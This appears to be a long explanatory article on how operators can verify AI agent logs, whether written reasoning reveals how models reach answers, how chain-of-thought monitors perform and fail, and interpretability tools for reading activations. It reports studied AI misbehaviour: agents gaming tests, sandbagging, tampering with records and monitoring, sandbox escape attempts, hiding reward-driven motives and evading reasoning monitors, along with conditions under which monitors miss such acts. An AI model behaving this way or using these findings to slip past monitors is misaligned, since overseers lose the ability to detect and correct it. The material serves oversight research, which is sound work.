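Here eₙ is the nth entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a 32-byte value. If somebody edits entry 500, its hash and every later one will no longer match. Anyone with full control of the log could recalculate all of these hashes, so the operator should send the latest one to an independent party, perhaps once a minute, so that nobody can later rewrite the entries it covers unnoticed.

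Public transparency logs arrange the hashes in a tree. In a log of a million entries, 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that a given entry is included. A second kind of proof shows that a newer version of the log differs from an older one only by added entries.

An operator can delete sensitive prompts without breaking the log's hash chain. The log can store a hash of each prompt combined with a random number, while the operator keeps the prompt and the number outside the log and can delete both. Without the random number, somebody could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it.

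A hash chain protects a log entry only once it is written. If a relay altered a tool call before it reached the log, the chain would preserve the altered version. Liu and colleagues tested an append-only log on the customer's side. Xie and colleagues report that attackers could get around it because it recorded only what the relay delivered.

To find such changes, an operator needs a record that didn't pass through the proxy. A company with its own provider account can compare request identifiers, models, times and token counts with the provider's records. If the provider stores responses, the company can also download some over a direct connection and compare the tool calls word for word. A relay's customer has no access to the relay's provider account, so its best check is to send some of the same requests to the official service.

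Signed responses would make this easier, because a customer could verify the provider's signature no matter how many relays the response passed through. Wu and colleagues point out that the signature would have to cover the tool calls and token counts as well as the text, and that the ordinary relay interfaces they tested don't support such signatures.

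## Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Suppose a log is authentic and the named model wrote every token in it. Someone who finds three paragraphs of reasoning above an answer will probably assume that they show how the model reached it. That assumption combines three claims:

1. The model generated the reasoning before the answer.
2. The answer depended on the reasoning, so different reasoning could have led to a different answer.
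3. The reasoning reports everything that mattered to the answer.

The order of the tokens in a stream of raw reasoning shows only that the reasoning came before the answer. For example, a user asks a model which of two flights to book and mentions that one airline treats its staff badly. The model compares prices and departure times, then recommends the other airline. The comparison came before the recommendation and may have affected it. But if the model would have picked the criticized airline without the user's remark, the reasoning omits a factor that changed the recommendation.

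Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect misbehavior from the evidence it has. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that successful monitoring doesn't establish how a model reached its answer. If an agent writes "the tests only check that the file exists" and then creates an empty file, a monitor can catch the cheating whether or not that sentence affected the agent's decision. Conversely, a faithful account of a difficult chemistry problem is of little use to a monitor that can't follow the chemistry.

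### Planting a hint

In the most common test of the third claim, researchers give the model a reason to change its answer and see whether it reports that reason. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint toward a different option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Then they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), used three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in the examples and the suggested option in the question.

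The result depends partly on what counts as mentioning the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), another hint study, first searches the reasoning for set phrases and classifies it as faithful if it finds one. Otherwise, three language models vote. One of the phrases is "Stanford professor", so reasoning that names the professor in passing and then gives some other justification would still be classified as faithful.

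Chance also affects the measured mention rate, because a model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose a model picks option B in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 runs with a hint that points to B. About 10 of those 60 answers would probably have been B anyway, so the hint changed about 50. If 15 of the 60 mention the hint, the mention rate is 25% among all the B answers, but it could be 30% among the answers that the hint changed.

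Much of the current debate goes back to a study that Anthropic published in April 2025. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. Both models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

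Zaman and Srivastava reply that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. A model given a hint toward B might examine B first, find a decent argument for it, and stop. Its answer would then follow from the written steps, but the hint test would classify the reasoning as unfaithful. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test rejected.

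This reply defends the second claim but not the third. A hint's absence from the written reasoning doesn't settle whether the model worked out its answer in writing. But if a hiring tool preferred one candidate because of a stray remark in the prompt, an investigator can't learn why from reasoning that omits the remark.

### Cutting the reasoning short

To test the second claim, researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. For example, they can cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer immediately. Suppose they remove all the reasoning on 100 questions with four options each. If 90 answers stay the same, the text probably made little difference to most of them. If only 30 stay the same, nearly all of them depended on the text, since random guessing would match about 25 of the original answers.

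Researchers can also insert an error in the model's written reasoning, for example by changing "17 × 6 = 102" to "17 × 6 = 112". If the final answer is then too high by the corresponding amount, the model used that line. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or may have corrected the mistake without comment.

Every extra token gives a model more computation, so removing its written reasoning might change its answer even if the content of the reasoning doesn't matter. One control is to replace the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need the content.

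Only someone who can supply or edit the model's reasoning can run these tests. DeepSeek's interface and serving engines that can force tokens allow this, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't let customers do it with current models. Research on prefills also found that models can sometimes recognize text they didn't write and may behave differently after it, which could affect the results.

A safer approach is to leave the reasoning unchanged and choose tasks that the model can't do without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) split one fact about an airline into a chain of facts about its owners and contractors, then scattered the links through the prompt. They tested each model with and without reasoning, and lengthened the chains until accuracy without reasoning collapsed. Six links were enough for most models,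 but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15.

### What a monitor can detect

Operators often care more about whether a monitor would notice a problem than about the exact cause of an answer. OpenAI's main test suite for such detection comes from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring monitorability* (2025). According to OpenAI's online summary, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds in 24 environments.

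| Kind of evaluation | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the answer | A planted hint |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorem needed for a math problem |
| Outcome | Whether the output has a particular property | A coding agent cheated on its tests |

The suite's score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

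g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases not flagged)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

Guan and colleagues found that most models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. An operator can therefore run a smaller model at a higher reasoning effort, which can match a larger model's ability and leave more text to check, though it uses more computation overall. Asking the model follow-up questions also improved monitoring.

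Duzan and Cooper Stickland suspected that such scores were too optimistic, because in many tests the prompt tells the model to hide something or gives it a reason to. They built pairs of tasks that include the same irrelevant detail, either as a casual remark, as in the flight example, or with an instruction to act on it and conceal it. They ran seven models on four types of task: everyday choices, ratings, difficult exam questions and coding. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning.

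The monitor detected 60% to 94% of the behavior changes caused by an explicit instruction. Models repeated the instruction in their reasoning despite being told to keep quiet. When the detail was only a casual remark, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points on two types of task and by 11 on a third, and stayed about the same on the fourth. The g-mean² scores for casual remarks were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81, compared with the roughly 0.7 to 0.8 that Guan and colleagues had reported across their suite.

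These conditions favored the monitor because the researchers told it exactly which detail to look for, which an operator's monitor would rarely know. However, the Claude models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the summarizer may have caused some of their misses.

On everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to 5% when the researchers added a system prompt of the kind a company might use to keep a model focused on relevant factors. The remarks still influenced the answers. A company that wrote such a prompt to reduce bias could see fewer signs of bias in the reasoning and wrongly conclude that the prompt had worked.

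Detection improved when the model could not be influenced without reasoning in writing. With the long chains of facts, detection rose from 12% to 51% on everyday choices, so the monitor still missed about half the cases.

### Problems solved without visible reasoning

A model needs to write out its reasoning only when a problem is too hard to solve otherwise, and the difficulty of the problems models can solve without doing so has risen quickly. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

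One test used math problems that models had to answer without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

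Other estimates are consistent with this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks to estimate how long a task can be, in human working time, for the model to have a 50% chance of completing it without written reasoning. The answer was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had estimated about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with the figure doubling roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would take 2.3 to 3.7 years. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who tested Astra had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, but Astra came out in September 2026.

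This weakens the second claim for many everyday requests. If a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, any reasoning it does write may be the actual calculation, a partial record of it, or an account of an answer it already had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so an operator can have almost nothing to read even though customers can't turn Astra's reasoning off.

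OpenAI found that this accounts for most of the drop in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's reasoning. On several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when Astra reasoned at length. It remained on others, including a test about health advice in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found the same failure with casual remarks.

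In that health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only outputs and actions also did better with Astra overall, but in one test involving confidential figures, this was because both models leaked the data and Astra was worse at hiding it.

Some tasks are still too long for a model to complete without writing out some of its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. A task that would take a person days should therefore still leave a written record of the model's reasoning, though the record may not cover every decision.

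### Control over written reasoning

Reasoning is also weaker evidence if the model can shape it on purpose. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities released CoT-Control, a benchmark that pairs ordinary questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of responses in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

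At that time, models could hardly control their written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models scored below 10%. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times. The Decoder gives the top score as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as about 15.4%. OpenAI presented the low scores as good news for monitoring.

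Six months later, the results had changed. OpenAI compared models on reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, three models were instructed to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to comply, then did not comply. Astra complied from the first letter. All three models got the right answer. In another example, Astra was instructed to think about something other than the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

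OpenAI doesn't know why control increased in Astra during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In the March study, reinforcement learning had reduced control by more than a factor of ten. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the reasoning text directly. It found that control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

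OpenAI's wider study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business site Инк reports that the study links the loss of transparency to models' growing ability, design choices, training methods and the wish to save computation. The wish to save computation is a difficult cause to address, because shorter reasoning makes a model cheaper and faster, which customers want.

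A model that can control its written reasoning won't necessarily use that control to deceive. In some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors, and OpenAI treats control as an indirect sign of risk. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six monitoring tests and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. A rise from 16.1% to 60.9% therefore can't be converted into a number of missed incidents.

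A model's written reasoning may become less revealing even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes training models on math reasoning rewritten in a particular style. Afterwards the models disclosed less about what they were doing, although tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. Asking the models to be transparent helped. An operator who fine-tunes an open-weight model to reason in a tidier style should therefore retest any monitor that relies on its reasoning.

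### When more reasoning made a monitor worse

Exame reports a case in which a monitor did worse when it had more information. In a simulated security exercise, UK AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records behind these figures or the reason the monitor got worse. If there were 100 records with violations, the 32-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If there were 25, the margin would be about 25 points, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 to 57 points. Both calculations treat the two sets of results as independent samples. The miss rates alone also don't show whether the monitor became worse at telling violations from honest work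 or only became less likely to flag records of either kind.

There are at least two plausible explanations. The reasoning may have made actions that looked suspicious by themselves seem innocent to the monitor. *A False Average* (2026) found that innocent-looking text can mislead monitors in this way when they rely heavily on reasoning. Alternatively, the monitor may have shared the agent's blind spots, since both models come from the same family. UK AISI raised this concern but could not easily test it because OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Repeating the test with another company's monitor would help separate the two explanations.

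Most of the other evidence favors showing the monitor the reasoning. In OpenAI's test suite, monitors that read Astra's reasoning, alone or with its actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. OpenAI tested the same agent as the UK AISI exercise, but on different tasks and with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Exame also mentions research presented at the machine learning conference ICML in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitors had missed when they saw only actions.

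The effect of showing a monitor the reasoning depends on the monitor and the kind of misbehavior, so an operator has to measure it. In the meantime, they can run one check on the actions alone and another on the actions plus the reasoning, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. In the UK AISI case, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because it would still have caught everything the actions-only check caught. Running both checks takes more computation and produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, the two together will flag between 1% and 2%.

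### Why monitors should still read it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It called this approach imperfect but promising, and warned that it might be fragile. Later evidence supports both the promise and the warning. A model may reveal its plans because the task forces it to think in writing, or because it tends to write things down even when it doesn't have to. Newer models show less of this tendency, but long and difficult work still forces them to think in writing.

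Reasoning can also show why a model did badly on a research task, when its actions look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed deliberately. A sentence such as "I should get some of these wrong" shows that the failure was deliberate. OpenAI gives this kind of deliberate underperformance as its main example of where actions are not enough. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on request without the monitors detecting it, so the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that a model lacked the ability.

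Evidence from real incidents is somewhat encouraging. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, writing on LessWrong in a personal capacity, said that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example by monitoring their reasoning, but expected this to become harder as models improve.

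The most worrying findings come from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something, removed its safeguards, or both. Researchers mostly don't know how often models behave this way in ordinary use, and the tests may not be representative. In a November study of six OpenAI models, the models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of the coding agent Codex. A model could behave worse in real use than in a test if it behaved well because it suspected the test, or better if it treated the test as a game.

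Models' reasoning is still becoming harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers track this decline through five conditions, all of which must hold for monitoring to work. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

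### Reading a log with raw reasoning, a summary or nothing

Raw reasoning is most useful when it contains something incriminating. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test to make the build pass, and its next tool call deletes the test, an investigator has good evidence of both the plan and the matching action. The reasoning may leave out other influences, but the investigator doesn't need a complete account to know that something went wrong.

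Reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence than reasoning that does, and how much weaker depends on the monitor's detection rate. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags 1% of the honest runs by mistake.

| Share of shortcuts the monitor flags | Chance of a shortcut if it raises an alarm | Chance of a shortcut if it doesn't |
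|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 12% | 57% | 9.0% |

At a detection rate of 90%, a clean record lowers the chance of a shortcut from 10% to about 1%. At a rate of 12%, which Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured for casual remarks before they made the reasoning necessary, it lowers the chance only to about 9%. A reader who doesn't know the detection rate for the kind of problem at issue can't tell how much a clean record lowers the chance.

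Readers need evidence beyond the text itself to support the claim that the answer depended on the reasoning. If the same model fails on similar problems when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, it probably needed the reasoning for this one. Another useful sign is a specific intermediate result, such as an unusual number, that appears in the reasoning and again in the next command. To find out whether a detail in the request that the reasoning doesn't mention affected the answer, the operator would have to run the request again without that detail.

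A summary of a model's reasoning supports fewer conclusions than the reasoning itself, because a second model has selected and reworded the content. If the summary includes a suspicious plan, the original reasoning probably did too, and the plan is worth checking against the tool calls. The absence of anything suspicious is harder to interpret, because the summarizer may have left something out. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what providers allow outsiders to check, describes a customer's ability to monitor OpenAI's reasoning models as structurally limited for this reason. Detection rates measured on raw reasoning don't apply to a monitor that reads summaries.

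When there is no reasoning text, the provider may have withheld it or the model may have written none. Neither case shows that the model acted without planning, since recent models can do a good deal of work without writing. The operator has to rely on actions and outputs, which are enough for some problems. In another UK AISI test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, or about 16% of all runs. For earlier models, fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded without an alarm. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, according to 凤凰网.

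## Whether activations show how a model reached its answer

When a log has little or no written reasoning, an operator who runs the model can examine its activations instead. Activations are part of the computation itself, but each one is a list of thousands of numbers that somebody has to interpret, so they are not necessarily better evidence than what the model writes.

Suppose a model answers "8" to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and a tool lists the word "spider" for an activation in a middle layer. To conclude that the model reached 8 by way of spiders, an investigator needs three claims:

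1. The activation contains information about spiders.
2. The model used that information to produce "8".
3. "Spider" is the right description, and not "small animal" or "thing with many legs".

Most tools for reading activations support only the first claim by themselves.

### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can detect something that has no effect on the model's answer. In a simplified example, an activation has only two numbers, the first measuring how formal the user's writing is and the second how British the spelling is. Later layers calculate a score by multiplying the first number by 3 and the second by 0, then adding the results. A probe that reads the second number could detect British spelling perfectly, but changing that number would never change the score.

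The probe might even predict the model's answers. If the British users in the sample also wrote more formally, high readings on the second number would correlate with high scores, even though only the first number affects the scores.

Activations contain traces of almost everything in the text, so they often include information the model doesn't use to produce its answer. To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

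### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector, and then the output matrix W that normally produces the logits:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the most likely tokens serve as a description of the activation. The method needs no training.

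*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports the top tokens read from activations at different layers of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens included "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This fits the idea that the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs, but it doesn't show that the second step depends on the first.

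The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because a model can represent the same concept differently at different depths. Suppose an early layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1). The output matrix, which is trained on the later form, might match (1, 0) to the word "been". The lens would then show "been" even though the activation represents "spider".

The tuned lens is meant to fix this by learning a translation for each layer. Developers train it to match the model's final output, so at earlier layers it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps an investigator wants to see.

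### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens calculates the translation from the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a tiny change to an activation at one layer affects the final activations at the same position and all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

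J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

In the example above, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output matrix would then match the result to "spider". If J changes nothing, the formula is the same as the logit lens. J only has to be calculated once, and after that, reading an activation takes little more than one extra matrix multiplication. On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21, several layers earlier than with the logit lens.

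Each token now has a direction in the activation space, so researchers can test whether the model uses what the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

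One objection is that the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

Another experiment distinguishes information that is present from information the model uses. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a question about it. "Spanish" was readable in all four kinds of task.

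| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The model needs some information about Spanish to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't get that information from the direction that the lens reads. An investigator who saw "Spanish" in the readout and assumed that this direction guided the continuation would be wrong.

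The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When it was asked how long a line was, it answered "46". This time numbers did appear in the readout, and swapping them changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss a well-practiced harmful behavior in the same way.

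The lens is also limited to describing activations in single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "user", "lie" and "model" doesn't show who is lying to whom. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.

Averaging can also hide an effect, because a direction that makes a word more likely in half the prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half has an average effect of zero. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the lens as a linear approximation of the later layers and finds that its readouts mainly reflect a few concepts the model may express soon. The field review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts the lens's usefulness for interventions as an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which are mainly reading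 tools.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A lens is limited to the model's vocabulary, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own set of features from a large sample of activations:

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Bf + b

The first step turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature values f, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation from f as ĥ. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to make ĥ close to h while keeping most features at zero.

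This produces numbered features without names. A person or another language model usually labels a feature by reading the texts that activated it most.

Features have helped explain model behavior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the problem, before the tool ran. Its estimated effect on the answer was larger than that of an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on that.

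Feature labels can be misleading. In *Quote*, the engine for forcing tokens, one feature was repeatedly active on tokens that the developers had inserted into a response. Its public label concerned an "invasive species", but the texts that activated it were mostly odd grammar and special characters. A forced token often breaks the grammar of a sentence, so the feature could be active for that reason alone, even though the label suggests that the model detected the insertion. *Quote* also has Claude write an interpretation from the labels, and Claude missed this problem, so an automatic summary can make a bad label more persuasive.

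To separate the two explanations, the developers could insert tokens that fit the grammar and compare them with ungrammatical text that the model or a user wrote without interference. If the feature were active on the ungrammatical text but not on the grammatical insertions, "odd grammar" would be the better label. The developers would also need to check the activations, because *Quote* recomputes them on a separate copy of the model.

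Even a label that fits all of a feature's examples can mislead. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that the examples don't show how reliably the feature responds to similar text. Suppose the 20 strongest examples for a feature all come from legal contracts, but it is active on only 300 of 1,000 contracts. Its activity may be good evidence that a text is a contract, but its inactivity is only weak evidence that the text isn't one.

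### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Developers usually build the oracle from a copy of the model they want to study. They put activations into the oracle's input in place of ordinary tokens and add a question, such as "What is the secret word?"

Anthropic trained its oracles on three kinds of task:

- answering questions about a model whose system prompt told it, for example, to act like a pirate;
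- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive;
- predicting the words before or after the point where the activation came from.

The paper then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One model had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from that model's activations. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, even though they had been trained only on activations from the models before the secrets were added.

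An oracle may work out something that the model didn't. In Anthropic's example, a model might have noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those facts and answer "Irish", and the investigator would wrongly attribute the conclusion to the model. An oracle might also recover the original text from the activations and answer by reading it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, along with invented and vague answers. The paper's improved training made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

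Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. A question such as "Is the model being deceptive?" also suggests an answer.

An oracle that performs well on average can still miss many lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The oracle scored a random lie above a random honest answer 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, it caught only 18 of 282 lies (6%) from one model, and 13% to 99% of lies from the other seven. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the oracle doesn't mention a concept that the activation contains. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent unless someone has measured how often the oracle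 misses that concept.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between them:

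loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts of their autoencoders on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text that could still be turned back into activations. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions matched anything the model used. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

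That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

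Natural language autoencoders have also helped in audits. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

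This is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed, so an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

Several details of the test also affect how far the result applies:

- The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. This is reasonable, but it favors tools that provide such evidence.
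- When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents that planted the motive, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder gave no benefit.
- An autoencoder trained on a later layer described particular habits but not the motive behind them.
- Sparse-autoencoder features didn't reliably help. They revealed habits such as adding chocolate to recipes but not what connected them.

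Describing every token of a transcript is also impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

### Whether to trust text generated from activations

Anyone can read a paragraph of English, which makes oracles and natural language autoencoders attractive. It also makes their mistakes easy to believe.

The best evidence for the autoencoder's text descriptions comes from findings that researchers could check another way. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian, the text described the user as Russian well before the model replied. This led researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

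Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to study whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They couldn't observe suspicion directly, so they changed things that should affect it. Descriptions mentioning a test became more common when they steered the model toward that idea and generally less common when they made prompts more realistic. Anthropic found such descriptions for 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and for less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens produced a match, so sampling more tokens would probably have raised the percentages. The figures are therefore best for comparing situations.

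Descriptions of a model's activations can also contain information that the model can't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

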